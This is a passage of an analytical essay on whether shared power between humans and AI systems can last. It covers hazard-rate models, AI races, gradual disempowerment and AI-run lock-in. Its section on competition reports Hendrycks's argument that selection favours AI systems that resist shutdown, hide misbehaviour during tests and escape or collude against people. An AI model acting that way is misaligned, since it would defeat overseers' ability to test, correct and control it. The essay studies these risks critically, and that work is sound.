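It also includes the warning that halving the risk every year never brings it to zero. That is true, but the total risk can still be small. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, so the chance that war ever happens is slightly less than 2%. Nye himself quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the year before, the chance of nuclear war over all time is about 5%.

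However, failure can be certain even when each crisis affects the next. Whether it is certain depends on how much people learn from a crisis and what they learn. Suppose that crises come every 20 years on average, and that the first has a 10% chance of ending in war. If surviving a crisis halves the chance that the next one ends in war, the risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and there is an 81% chance that war never comes.

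Now suppose that surviving a crisis makes later crises rarer but no less dangerous. The average wait doubles each time, to 40 years, then 80, then 160, but every crisis still has a 10% chance of ending in war. War is then certain eventually, because there is always another crisis. More than half of such worlds go to war by their seventh crisis, which comes after about 2,500 years on average. People in these worlds learn only from crises, so they learn more slowly as crises become rarer.

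A crisis can also make the next one more likely. Hellman (*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2022) estimates that the world was pulling the trigger in nuclear roulette once every 15 years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it. Graves points out that the number of states with nuclear weapons grew from five in 1970 to nine in 2019, and thinks any model with a constant or declining risk is therefore probably wrong.

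Graves nevertheless uses a constant rate for a first estimate, which puts the chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years at 11%. But he assumes one major crisis every 57 years, each with about a 44% chance of leading to war, which seems to imply about 27%.

Hellman also uses a constant rate, although he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. He does so because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come. A constant rate is sensible for forecasting a few decades, but it is not evidence that the risk will still be as high in a thousand years. War is inevitable only if the risk stays high forever, or at least never falls too fast.

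### Competition that favours self-serving AI

A mixed order could also fail without any accident, if the AI systems that spread most widely are the ones least inclined to share power. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks this is the likely result of competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection applies to anything that meets three conditions: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well.

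Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. A system with the rule "don't get caught" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will tend to earn more for its owner. Systems that are hard to switch off will tend to outlast those that aren't. Some developers may build systems that care about people, but others will build ones that don't, and those may win more business. These traits could spread quickly, because a generation of AI systems might last only minutes.

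In a mixed order, each side needs the other's cooperation, but Hendrycks expects this to be temporary. An AI system about as capable as a person may gain from trading favours with people, but a far more capable one would gain more from dealing with its own kind, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Designing AI systems to work properly only if humans are doing well might help for a while, but a system that escaped this restriction would be more efficient and tend to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, warns that AI systems could expand their influence in ways that people can't reverse.

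A small advantage can turn a tiny minority into a majority if it lasts. If one AI system in a thousand is self-serving, and such systems multiply 5% faster than the rest in each generation, they are in the majority after 142 generations. People can prevent this by finding and deleting just 6% of the self-serving systems in each generation. The ratio of self-serving systems to the rest then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 per generation, so they gradually disappear.

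People would therefore have to keep punishing self-serving behaviour enough to outweigh its benefits. Hendrycks doubts that this is easy, because tests favour systems that behave well only during tests. He compares them to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. In the example above, if better concealment meant that people caught 4% of self-serving systems instead of 6%, these systems would start to spread again.

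In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI evolution is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to develop further and can choose docile ones. The more foresight people use in these choices, the less the process resembles blind natural selection, so even intense market competition need not produce selfish AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

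In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without human control. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts a similar distinction but thinks the dangerous setting is further away than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues note that he agrees with them about how serious uncontrolled evolution would be, and they argue for precautions before there is scientific certainty. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system becomes able to evolve.

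Müller and colleagues also object that human breeders will see how an AI system behaves but not how it works inside. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders succeeded for millennia without understanding genetics. This is a good answer for systems that behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, but a weaker one for systems that can recognise a test, because dogs don't pretend to be tame when a breeder is watching.

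If Boudry and Friederich are right, competition does not doom a mixed order as long as people control which AI systems reproduce. But people would have to keep that control forever. If self-replicating systems have a fixed chance of escaping each century, they will escape eventually, and they may be very hard to get rid of. As Boudry points out in Quillette, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

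An escape would not necessarily end the mixed order. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. He thinks people will need docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. The comparison with parasites is only partly reassuring, because parasites need their hosts, whereas Hendrycks expects AI systems to stop needing people.

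Hendrycks also proposes a coalition of AI systems and humans, which he calls a Leviathan, to stop any single system from seizing power. It would work only while no system was stronger than all the others combined, and collusion by its AI members against people would be catastrophic. He regards the victory of selfish AI as the default outcome but not an inevitable one, because he thinks people can escape the logic of natural selection if they cooperate to reduce competition.

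### Erosion without a crisis

Humans could lose their power even if no AI system tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work, the same might become true of every state.

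Each step towards humans losing influence could be sensible for the person who takes it. A company automates its management because its competitors have done so, and a ministry automates its services because this is cheaper and more reliable. A student decides not to spend ten years learning a profession that AI will soon take over. Nobody has to want the overall result, but people who refuse to go along tend to lose out to those who do.

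People might notice what was happening and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedies could move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. The companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion. In the past, even terrible regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but an automated regime might survive that failure.

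*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why the loss could be hard to undo. Up to a "reversibility threshold", institutions can rebuild the human skills they have lost. Beyond it, rebuilding would take such large and lasting investment that no institution could justify it when AI already does the work better. For instance, a country might be able to retrain its tax inspectors while some experienced ones are still alive to teach, but find it far too expensive a generation later. The paper also warns that official channels for objections can speed up the process, because they make institutions look responsive and so make it easier for them to hand over more decisions.

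Beyond this threshold, recovery is very unlikely but may not be impossible. If AI systems became unreliable, or a war destroyed the data centres, it might be worth training people again. The loss could also be hard to see, because humans could keep formal authority after losing real influence, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. Parliaments might still vote on laws that no member could understand or change.

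Steady erosion can make failure certain without a constant hazard. In the random walk from the previous section, an order that starts at strength 50 and loses strength in 60% of periods can't fail in the first 49 periods, so its hazard over that time is zero. But it is certain to fail eventually, after only 250 periods on average. Doubling its starting strength would only double its average life.

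The random walk also ends in certain failure when gains and losses are equally likely, so stopping the erosion isn't enough to make the order last forever. People have to make it grow stronger on average.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would probably fight back, forming movements, making demands and coming into conflict over AI, possibly well before the most powerful systems arrive. The most important disruptions might come from the expectation of powerful AI as well as from AI itself.

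This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, though mainly to argue that they might fail to. They also think intervention is still possible and suggest measures such as compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the more people gain by evading it. A country that adopts strict limits alone may also fall behind its rivals. In their view, nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the erosion.

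Jedlička's point makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not make a mixed order safe, because a large social conflict over AI would itself be a shock. The conflict might restore the balance between humans and AI systems, but it might also lead to a war that destroys both, or to a ban that permanently ends power-sharing.

### Losing the ability to learn from a crisis

The erosion of human influence also weakens Nye's reply when that reply is applied to a mixed order. After the Cuban missile crisis, the leaders who had faced the danger were still in charge and could act on what they had learned. If human influence is shrinking, people may come out of each crisis with less power to prevent the next one. Shocks could then become more dangerous over time even if they became no more frequent or severe.

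Someone could therefore accept that nuclear war is avoidable and still expect shared power to fail. Experience can lower the hazard only if somebody can learn from a crisis and change how the order works. AI systems might do this better than people. But if people could not make those changes themselves, human power would last only as long as the AI systems kept protecting it.

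## The view that danger peaks and then fades

Many people who take the danger of human extinction seriously expect it to pass. They think humanity is in a "time of perils" because it became powerful enough to destroy itself before it learned how to avoid doing so. If it survives the next few centuries, they think it could be safe for a very long time. If they are right, a mixed order would have to survive a limited number of dangerous years, after which its hazard might fall fast enough for it to last.

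The astronomer Carl Sagan made the phrase famous in the 1990s. He supposed that civilisations on many planets reach this stage, and that some learn to limit the use of their new powers while others perish. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be far worse, because the earth may stay habitable for a billion years and the history of civilisation so far may be only a tiny part of the whole. But as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today can hope for such a long future only if the high rate is temporary.

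### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

In *The Precipice*, Ord turned the idea into a plan for humanity to first escape the immediate dangers and then build lasting safeguards against later ones. He compares the total risk over all time to a budget that no generation can refill.

Ord thinks the risk could keep falling without ever greater effort, because some safeguards work for many centuries, such as research into the dangers, institutions that manage them, and a culture of patience and prudence. If each century's work permanently removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a constant amount of work would produce Ord's falling series. But if the safeguards lost a tenth of their strength every century, constant effort could never build up more than ten centuries' worth of protection. A risk that began at 1% per century would then level off at about 0.35%, so catastrophe would be certain in the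 end.

There may also be only so many dangerous technologies to discover. If twenty remain and each carries a 2% risk of catastrophe when it arrives, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving them all. Ord adds that technology may eventually reach a ceiling, after which no new dangers would appear. Neither point applies to dangers that persist after discovery. Nuclear weapons have been a threat since 1945, and a civilisation that had invented everything would face the dangers of all its inventions at once. A ceiling on technology therefore makes survival possible only if protection against the old dangers keeps improving after new ones stop appearing.

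In a 2022 comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and he described what might protect it. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and neutral countries could survive the dark, cold years after a nuclear war. Local production would let economies regrow when supply chains broke, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably do what people want, would stop misaligned ones. AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

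Another commenter objected that misaligned AI systems might still carry a risk of 1–5% per century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI system is most dangerous while it has room to multiply. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive today. Once trustworthy systems had filled that capacity, a new rogue system would have no spare energy to use and would be vastly outnumbered.

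Shulman puts the remaining risk at something like one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as our world being a simulation that somebody might switch off. That is still a hazard floor, but at that rate humanity would have an even chance of lasting 69 million years.

He also thinks that humanity is more likely than not to reach this safe state, and that even a 50% chance of reaching it would make the expected future very long. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk settles at one in a million per century and a 50% chance that it stays at 1%. The expected future is then about 500,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the safe case. Averaging the two risks into a constant 0.5% per century would give only 200 centuries. The argument is correct about the average length of the future, but the chance of lasting even 1,000 centuries is still only about one half.

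Most of Shulman's list would also protect a mixed order, since fewer people would die in a pandemic or a war whoever held power. The AI police are a more doubtful benefit, because in a world with trillions of AI systems for every person, humans would hold power only if those systems let them. Shulman's safe state might therefore protect human lives much better than it protects human power.

### Getting through the dangerous years sooner

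Even if safety is technically possible, somebody has to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the time-of-perils hypothesis without defending it. They offer an economic defence, which grew out of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019).

They begin with a model in which nobody makes any choices. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Some technologies add danger, such as methods for engineering viruses, and others reduce it, such as vaccines, so the hazard rate can rise or fall as A grows. The total hazard is

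∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. Dividing by the speed gives the time that civilisation spends at each level, so the formula adds up the danger of every level multiplied by the time spent there.

Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving it is 61% if it takes 100 years and 78% if it takes 50. So if the total hazard is finite, progressing faster reduces it, even if the hazard rate rises at first. If the total is infinite, a temporary burst of progress makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way.

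A permanent increase in the speed of technological growth can make the total hazard over all time finite instead of infinite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time t, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, its total is infinite, and catastrophe is certain eventually. If A grows like t², the hazard rate falls like 1/t², its total is finite, and it is possible to survive forever.

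In this model, returning to an earlier stage of development doesn't improve a civilisation's chance of long-term survival. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but a civilisation that went back to it would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again. People who care only about the next few decades may still have a reason to slow development, since the hazard rate could rise before it falls.

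All this assumes that technology eventually becomes safe, but nothing in the model implies that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a decision-maker who can spend resources on safety.

### Why safety is a luxury

In the second model, A is the most that people could consume if they ignored all danger, and it grows at a constant rate g. A planner chooses x, the fraction of this that they actually consume, so consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes on safety. Part of it might be money for pandemic detection, and part might be income that people forgo because the law bans a profitable but dangerous technology. The hazard rate is

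δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They also assume that β is greater than 1, which means that the first sacrifices for safety reduce the hazard more than later ones do.

The most important assumption about the hazard is that β is greater than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. But if people keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the new wealth on safety, x halves, which divides the hazard rate by four, so the two changes together cut it in half. If β were no greater than α, people could never reduce the danger without becoming poorer, and they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

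The planner wants to maximise people's expected welfare over time, discounting the future at a rate ρ, and needs no special concern for distant generations. The benefit of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−γ), where C is consumption, so γ measures how quickly that benefit falls as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, doubling someone's consumption reduces the benefit of an extra unit to 35% of what it was.

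A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because people badly need everything they produce. As technology improves, the hazard rate rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so the planner begins to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economists' curve for pollution, which may rise as a poor country industrialises and fall once the country is rich enough to clean up.

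### The condition for survival

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. Imagine that the planner considers letting people consume 1% more. The benefit is 1% of C, multiplied by C^(−γ) for each unit, or 1% of C^(1−γ). The hazard rate rises by about β%, which costs 1% of β × δ × v, where v is the value of civilisation's future. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, she chooses x so that the benefit equals the cost. This gives

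δ = C^(1−γ) ÷ (β × v).

If γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so v cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially. The hazard rate therefore falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Its total over all time is finite, so survival is possible.

If γ is 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, so the value of the future grows in proportion to time. The hazard rate then falls like 1/t, which is just too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. If γ is less than 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant. Survival therefore has a positive probability if and only if γ is greater than 1.

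Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from economics. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from people with ordinary incomes, while the condition concerns choices by people who may be thousands of times richer.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They use γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and technological growth of 2% a year. The hazard rate reaches 0.1% a year in 2024, peaks at about 0.18% around 2049 and then declines. The chance of surviving forever after 2024 is about 65%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because they chose the parameters to match the *Stern Review*'s 0.1% and to put the peak near 2049.

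In the long run the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. About nine-tenths of the risk remaining in 2024 comes after the peak. Three centuries after the peak, people give up more than 97% of what they could consume, although they are still getting richer because technology grows faster than the fraction they consume shrinks.

Survival also depends on continued rapid growth. If technology grew like a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, survival would be possible only if k were greater than (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)). With the numbers in the simulation, this threshold is 5. Technology that grew like t⁴ would still make people richer without limit, but too slowly for survival to be possible.

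A one-off leap forward has a much smaller effect. Jumping ten years ahead in 2024 would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

### When safety does not keep up

Faster growth lowers the total hazard in the simulation partly because the planner responds to it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable whatever happens to technology, and the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k − 2). If faster technological progress raises k from below 1 to above 1, the total hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. Even a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts that chance from 14% to 0.7%.

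This could easily happen in a mixed order. New AI systems might arrive every few months, while courts, elections and treaties change over years or decades. If the safeguards of human power can't speed up when AI does, faster progress makes each year more dangerous without making the safeguards arrive any sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures can reverse their result, but they think the failures would have to be severe and lasting. They also say the result is not an argument against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

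2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, concludes more boldly from their work that risk is something to outrun. This fits the model without a planner, but in the model with one, technology always adds danger, and people survive only because they give up a growing share of what they could consume.

### Having a technology and developing it

Some risks come from a state of the world, such as the existence of nuclear arsenals, and last as long as that state does. Others come from a transition, such as the first test of an AI system whose effects nobody can predict. For a pure transition risk, speed may not matter. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether the experiments take one year or a hundred. Stopping after five would raise it to about 95%.

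In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader compared the problem to walking or running through rain. If the rain is falling, running a fixed distance keeps you drier than walking it, because you spend less time in the rain. If the drops hang motionless in the air, you hit the same number at any speed.

To include transition risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by (dA/dt)^ζ. If ζ is 1 and policy is fixed, the speed of progress does not affect the total hazard. If ζ is greater than 1, experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next, so faster progress increases the total. If ζ is less than 1, faster progress reduces it.

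The best speed depends on how the two kinds of risk combine. Suppose a civilisation needs 100 more inventions to become safe and faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until it has them all, while each invention carries a risk of 0.001% multiplied by the number of inventions made that year. The total hazard is about 0.1 at either one invention a year, where nearly all of it is state risk, or 100 a year, where nearly all of it comes from the inventions. At ten a year it is only about 0.02. A civilisation that stopped inventing before it became safe would face the state risk forever.

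In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly conclude that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because risky technology already exists. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they add that the safest rate may be finite if faster experimentation makes each step more dangerous.

In the December 2024 draft, a brief acceleration after the planner starts spending on safety reduces the total hazard if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ. This generous limit depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new viruses, which protects against every laboratory in a city. Other measures, such as safety cabinets, have to be provided for each laboratory separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings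 from shared protection.

Estimates differ on how much an immediate halt would reduce the risk. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, mostly from technologies that did not yet exist. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader calculated from Ord's figures that a halt might cut the century's human-made risk from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied in 2020 that the then-current risk was much lower than Ord's average for the century. If the risk was 1% per century, he guessed that a halt would reduce it only to about 0.8%, because most of it came from existing weapons and an unstable climate.

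The two answers are compatible. A halt in 2020 would have prevented the larger dangers that people expected later, but it would have done little about the dangers that already existed. Those would have remained forever, with no chance of inventing a way to escape them.

Both kinds of risk matter in a mixed order. Training a much more capable AI system and giving it authority is a transition, and if the danger lies mainly in the transition itself, going faster doesn't reduce it. Depending on AI systems that could turn against people is a state, and it is dangerous for as long as it lasts.

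### When competition sets the safety budget

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner controls the whole world's budget. Shulman thinks this assumes away nearly all of the problem. He points out that a planner who cared about everyone would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war, and would have invested enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19. He was criticizing Aschenbrenner's earlier model, but the criticism applies equally to this one.

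Present spending on AI safety is far below what such a planner would choose. The economist Charles Jones calculates that if existential risk is around 1%, the best response is to spend about 2% of GDP on reducing it, which for the United States alone would be more than $500 billion a year. According to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count income lost to regulation as a sacrifice for safety.

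Spending on safety is low partly because each country pays the full cost of its own measures but shares the benefit with everyone else. If ten equal countries each control a tenth of the world's dangerous activity and care only about their own people, the simulated hazard rate peaks about 80 years later and at five times the level, with the other numbers unchanged. The chance of survival falls from 65% to about 10%. Survival remains possible because people in every country still become richer and care less about extra consumption. The hazard rate eventually declines by the same 0.4% a year as before.

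Shulman goes further, arguing that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that wealth does not remove this fear. A rich country may have no use for more luxuries but still pay almost anything to avoid defeat.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft student thesis, uses a model to suggest when wealth would be enough to end an AI race. In the model, two teams each decide how much AI to use. More AI makes the world richer but also more likely to end. The winner gets the full benefit, and the loser gets a fraction of it. The leading team uses just enough AI that its rival would rather lose than accept the extra danger of overtaking.

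In Currie's main example, the loser gets 70% of what the winner gets, and the leader has only half the lead it would need to act like a planner. A planner would use AI until consumption had risen 55-fold, with a 67% chance of survival. In the race, consumption rises about a million-fold and the chance of survival is 25%. If the leader's lead were half as large, the chance of survival would be about 3%.

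The race ends because the prize for winning matters less as both teams grow richer. But this depends on how well the winner treats the loser. If the loser got only 1% of the winner's consumption, the leader would have to go so far to deter its rival that the chance of survival would be less than one in a billion. Growing wealth can reduce the incentive to race when the teams are competing to be richest, but it does so much less when the loser expects to lose everything.

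Competing powers would behave more like a single planner only if something restrained their competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three things that could in principle do this: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. The last may suit a mixed order best, because states and AI systems that could easily defend themselves could put more resources into safety without first agreeing to share a government.

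### When AI systems hold the wealth

The argument that safety is a luxury depends on the preferences of whoever controls most of the money, and in a mixed order that might not be humans. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume humans are still in charge. If AI systems with fixed goals of their own take control first, the spending that would have reduced the danger may never happen.

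If AI systems controlled the budget and wanted to survive as much as people do, they might still tire of wealth more slowly. A person can enjoy only so many houses, but a system that wants to build as many computers as possible may value the billionth nearly as much as the first. If γ were 0.5 and the rest of the simulation stayed the same, the hazard rate would settle at 0.5% a year. Half of such worlds would end within about 140 years of reaching that rate, and all would end eventually. A more patient system would accept a lower rate, but that rate would not keep falling either.

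AI systems would also have less reason to pay for protection against dangers that threaten only people. They would want to prevent a war that destroyed the power grid, but a pandemic that killed every human might do them little harm once they could run the grid themselves. Humans would then have to pay for their own protection with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, while the technology that endangered them kept improving.

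Even if humans kept all the wealth, they might not spend it on keeping their power. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and welfare in their model depends only on consumption. By this definition, people who lost all influence but lived in comfort would not have suffered a catastrophe. If handing decisions to AI systems made everyone richer, the planner would have no reason to stop, and the hazard rate in the model could fall towards zero while the mixed order ended.

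## The view that AI-run institutions could make failure rare enough

Someone who doubts that people will keep paying for safety might still hope for an institution that protects itself. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that such institutions would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which values or institutions are fixed so firmly that they last for an extremely long time. They leave open whether anyone will create such an institution.

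### Removing the usual causes of death

States have often fallen to foreign enemies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Others changed course when a leader died and the successor had different ideas, or when a new technology helped new values spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Many fell to coups and revolutions, often because soldiers or police refused to defend them.

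Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove all these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems don't age, and backup copies would protect them from assassins. New technologies would stop upsetting the balance of power once one institution was far ahead of everyone else, or once there was nothing important left to invent. A regime with loyal AI soldiers and officials wouldn't need human supporters, so losing them couldn't bring it down. It could also afford to watch anyone who might attack it, since computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost only about $10 an hour to rent in 2022.

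It is unclear how much some of these changes would help. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* adds that people may want to improve their society, a cause of change that technology would not remove.

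An institution also has to keep to its original purpose. A written constitution doesn't settle questions that its writers never considered, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. With AGI, the founders could store a mind instead of a text, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with them. When a dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind and ask it for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

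The AI systems doing the daily work would learn from experience, which might cause their goals to drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a state the institution has tested thoroughly, and having less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed.

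### Why copies are so effective

Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a bit, a 0 or a 1. Each year, every copy has an independent chance q of flipping. At the end of the year, the institution resets all the copies to the majority value. It loses the original value only if more than half the copies flip in the same year.

With three copies, the chance of this is 3q²(1 − q) + q³. The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can flip, and the second covers all three flipping. If q is 1%, the total is about 0.03%, so two extra copies make the loss more than 30 times less likely.

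With n copies, each particular pattern of flips in which at least half the copies flip has a probability of at most (q(1 − q))^(n/2), as long as q is below 1/2. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns in all, so the chance of losing the value is at most

2ⁿ × (q(1 − q))^(n/2) = (2√(q(1 − q)))ⁿ.

For q = 1%, the bound is about 0.2ⁿ. It falls exponentially with the number of copies, while the cost of storage rises only linearly.

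The same method works for computation. A computer can do each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues cite a result, going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, that the amount of hardware per step only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps to keep the overall error rate constant.

In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Philip Trammell objected that any fixed amount of copying will eventually fail, and asked how much would be needed to last a billion years. Lukas Finnveden replied with the example of ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. If the computer resets each bit daily to the majority value among its copies, the results are as follows:

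- With one copy, a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping.
- With three copies, a single bit is almost certain to last, but a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would probably still contain a million errors or more.
- With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of lasting without a single error.

Earthquakes and careless staff can destroy a whole machine, so Finnveden's scheme also stores the data at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and staff restore it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site is always working. The two precautions together take up 25 times as much storage as the original data. That would be a lot of storage for everything a civilisation recorded, but little for the minds of a few decision-makers.

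Trammell is right that a fixed number of copies fails eventually. Over a trillion years, the scheme with five copies of each bit has about a 9% chance of letting an error into the petabyte. Seven copies would cut that to about 1 in 200 billion. An institution that slowly added copies could therefore keep the total risk from random errors small forever, as Sandberg and Armstrong proved for backups in general.

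### Failures that all the copies share

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a single event corrupts every copy at once. The table compares the yearly chance of losing the original value with and without this shared risk, when each copy has a 1% chance of failing on its own.

| Copies | Independent failures only | With a shared danger |
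|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 5 | 1 in 102,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 97,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

If the shared danger has probability c and independent failures have probability P, the total probability of loss is c + (1 − c)P. More copies reduce P but not c, so c is a hazard floor. If c is 1 in 100,000 a year, the value has less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies there are. After the seventh copy, almost the only way to make the value safer is to reduce the shared danger.

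Storing copies far apart helps protect them from physical dangers. A meteor that hits one computer destroys every copy inside it, but a copy on another continent survives, and few natural disasters reach every continent. The worst asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and blocking sunlight for years. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

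Distance doesn't help if all the copies share the same flaw in reasoning. In the same *AGI and Lock-In* discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparent proof that a new design would produce twice as much. The proof is wrong, but it exploits a flaw that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so they accept it and fill their part of the universe with something worthless.

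Voting can't correct this error, because a thousand copies of the same judge will all make it. Independent judges help only if each is right more often than not. If each has a 40% chance of being wrong about a hard question, a majority vote of five such judges has a 32% chance of being wrong, but if each has a 60% chance, the vote's chance rises to 68%.

Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and asking many people and AI systems to review it. He guessed that a competent civilisation that cared about being right would probably succeed. He said it could also forbid all its AI systems to do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy, but he called this a bad idea. Dai doubted that such a ban would be possible, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

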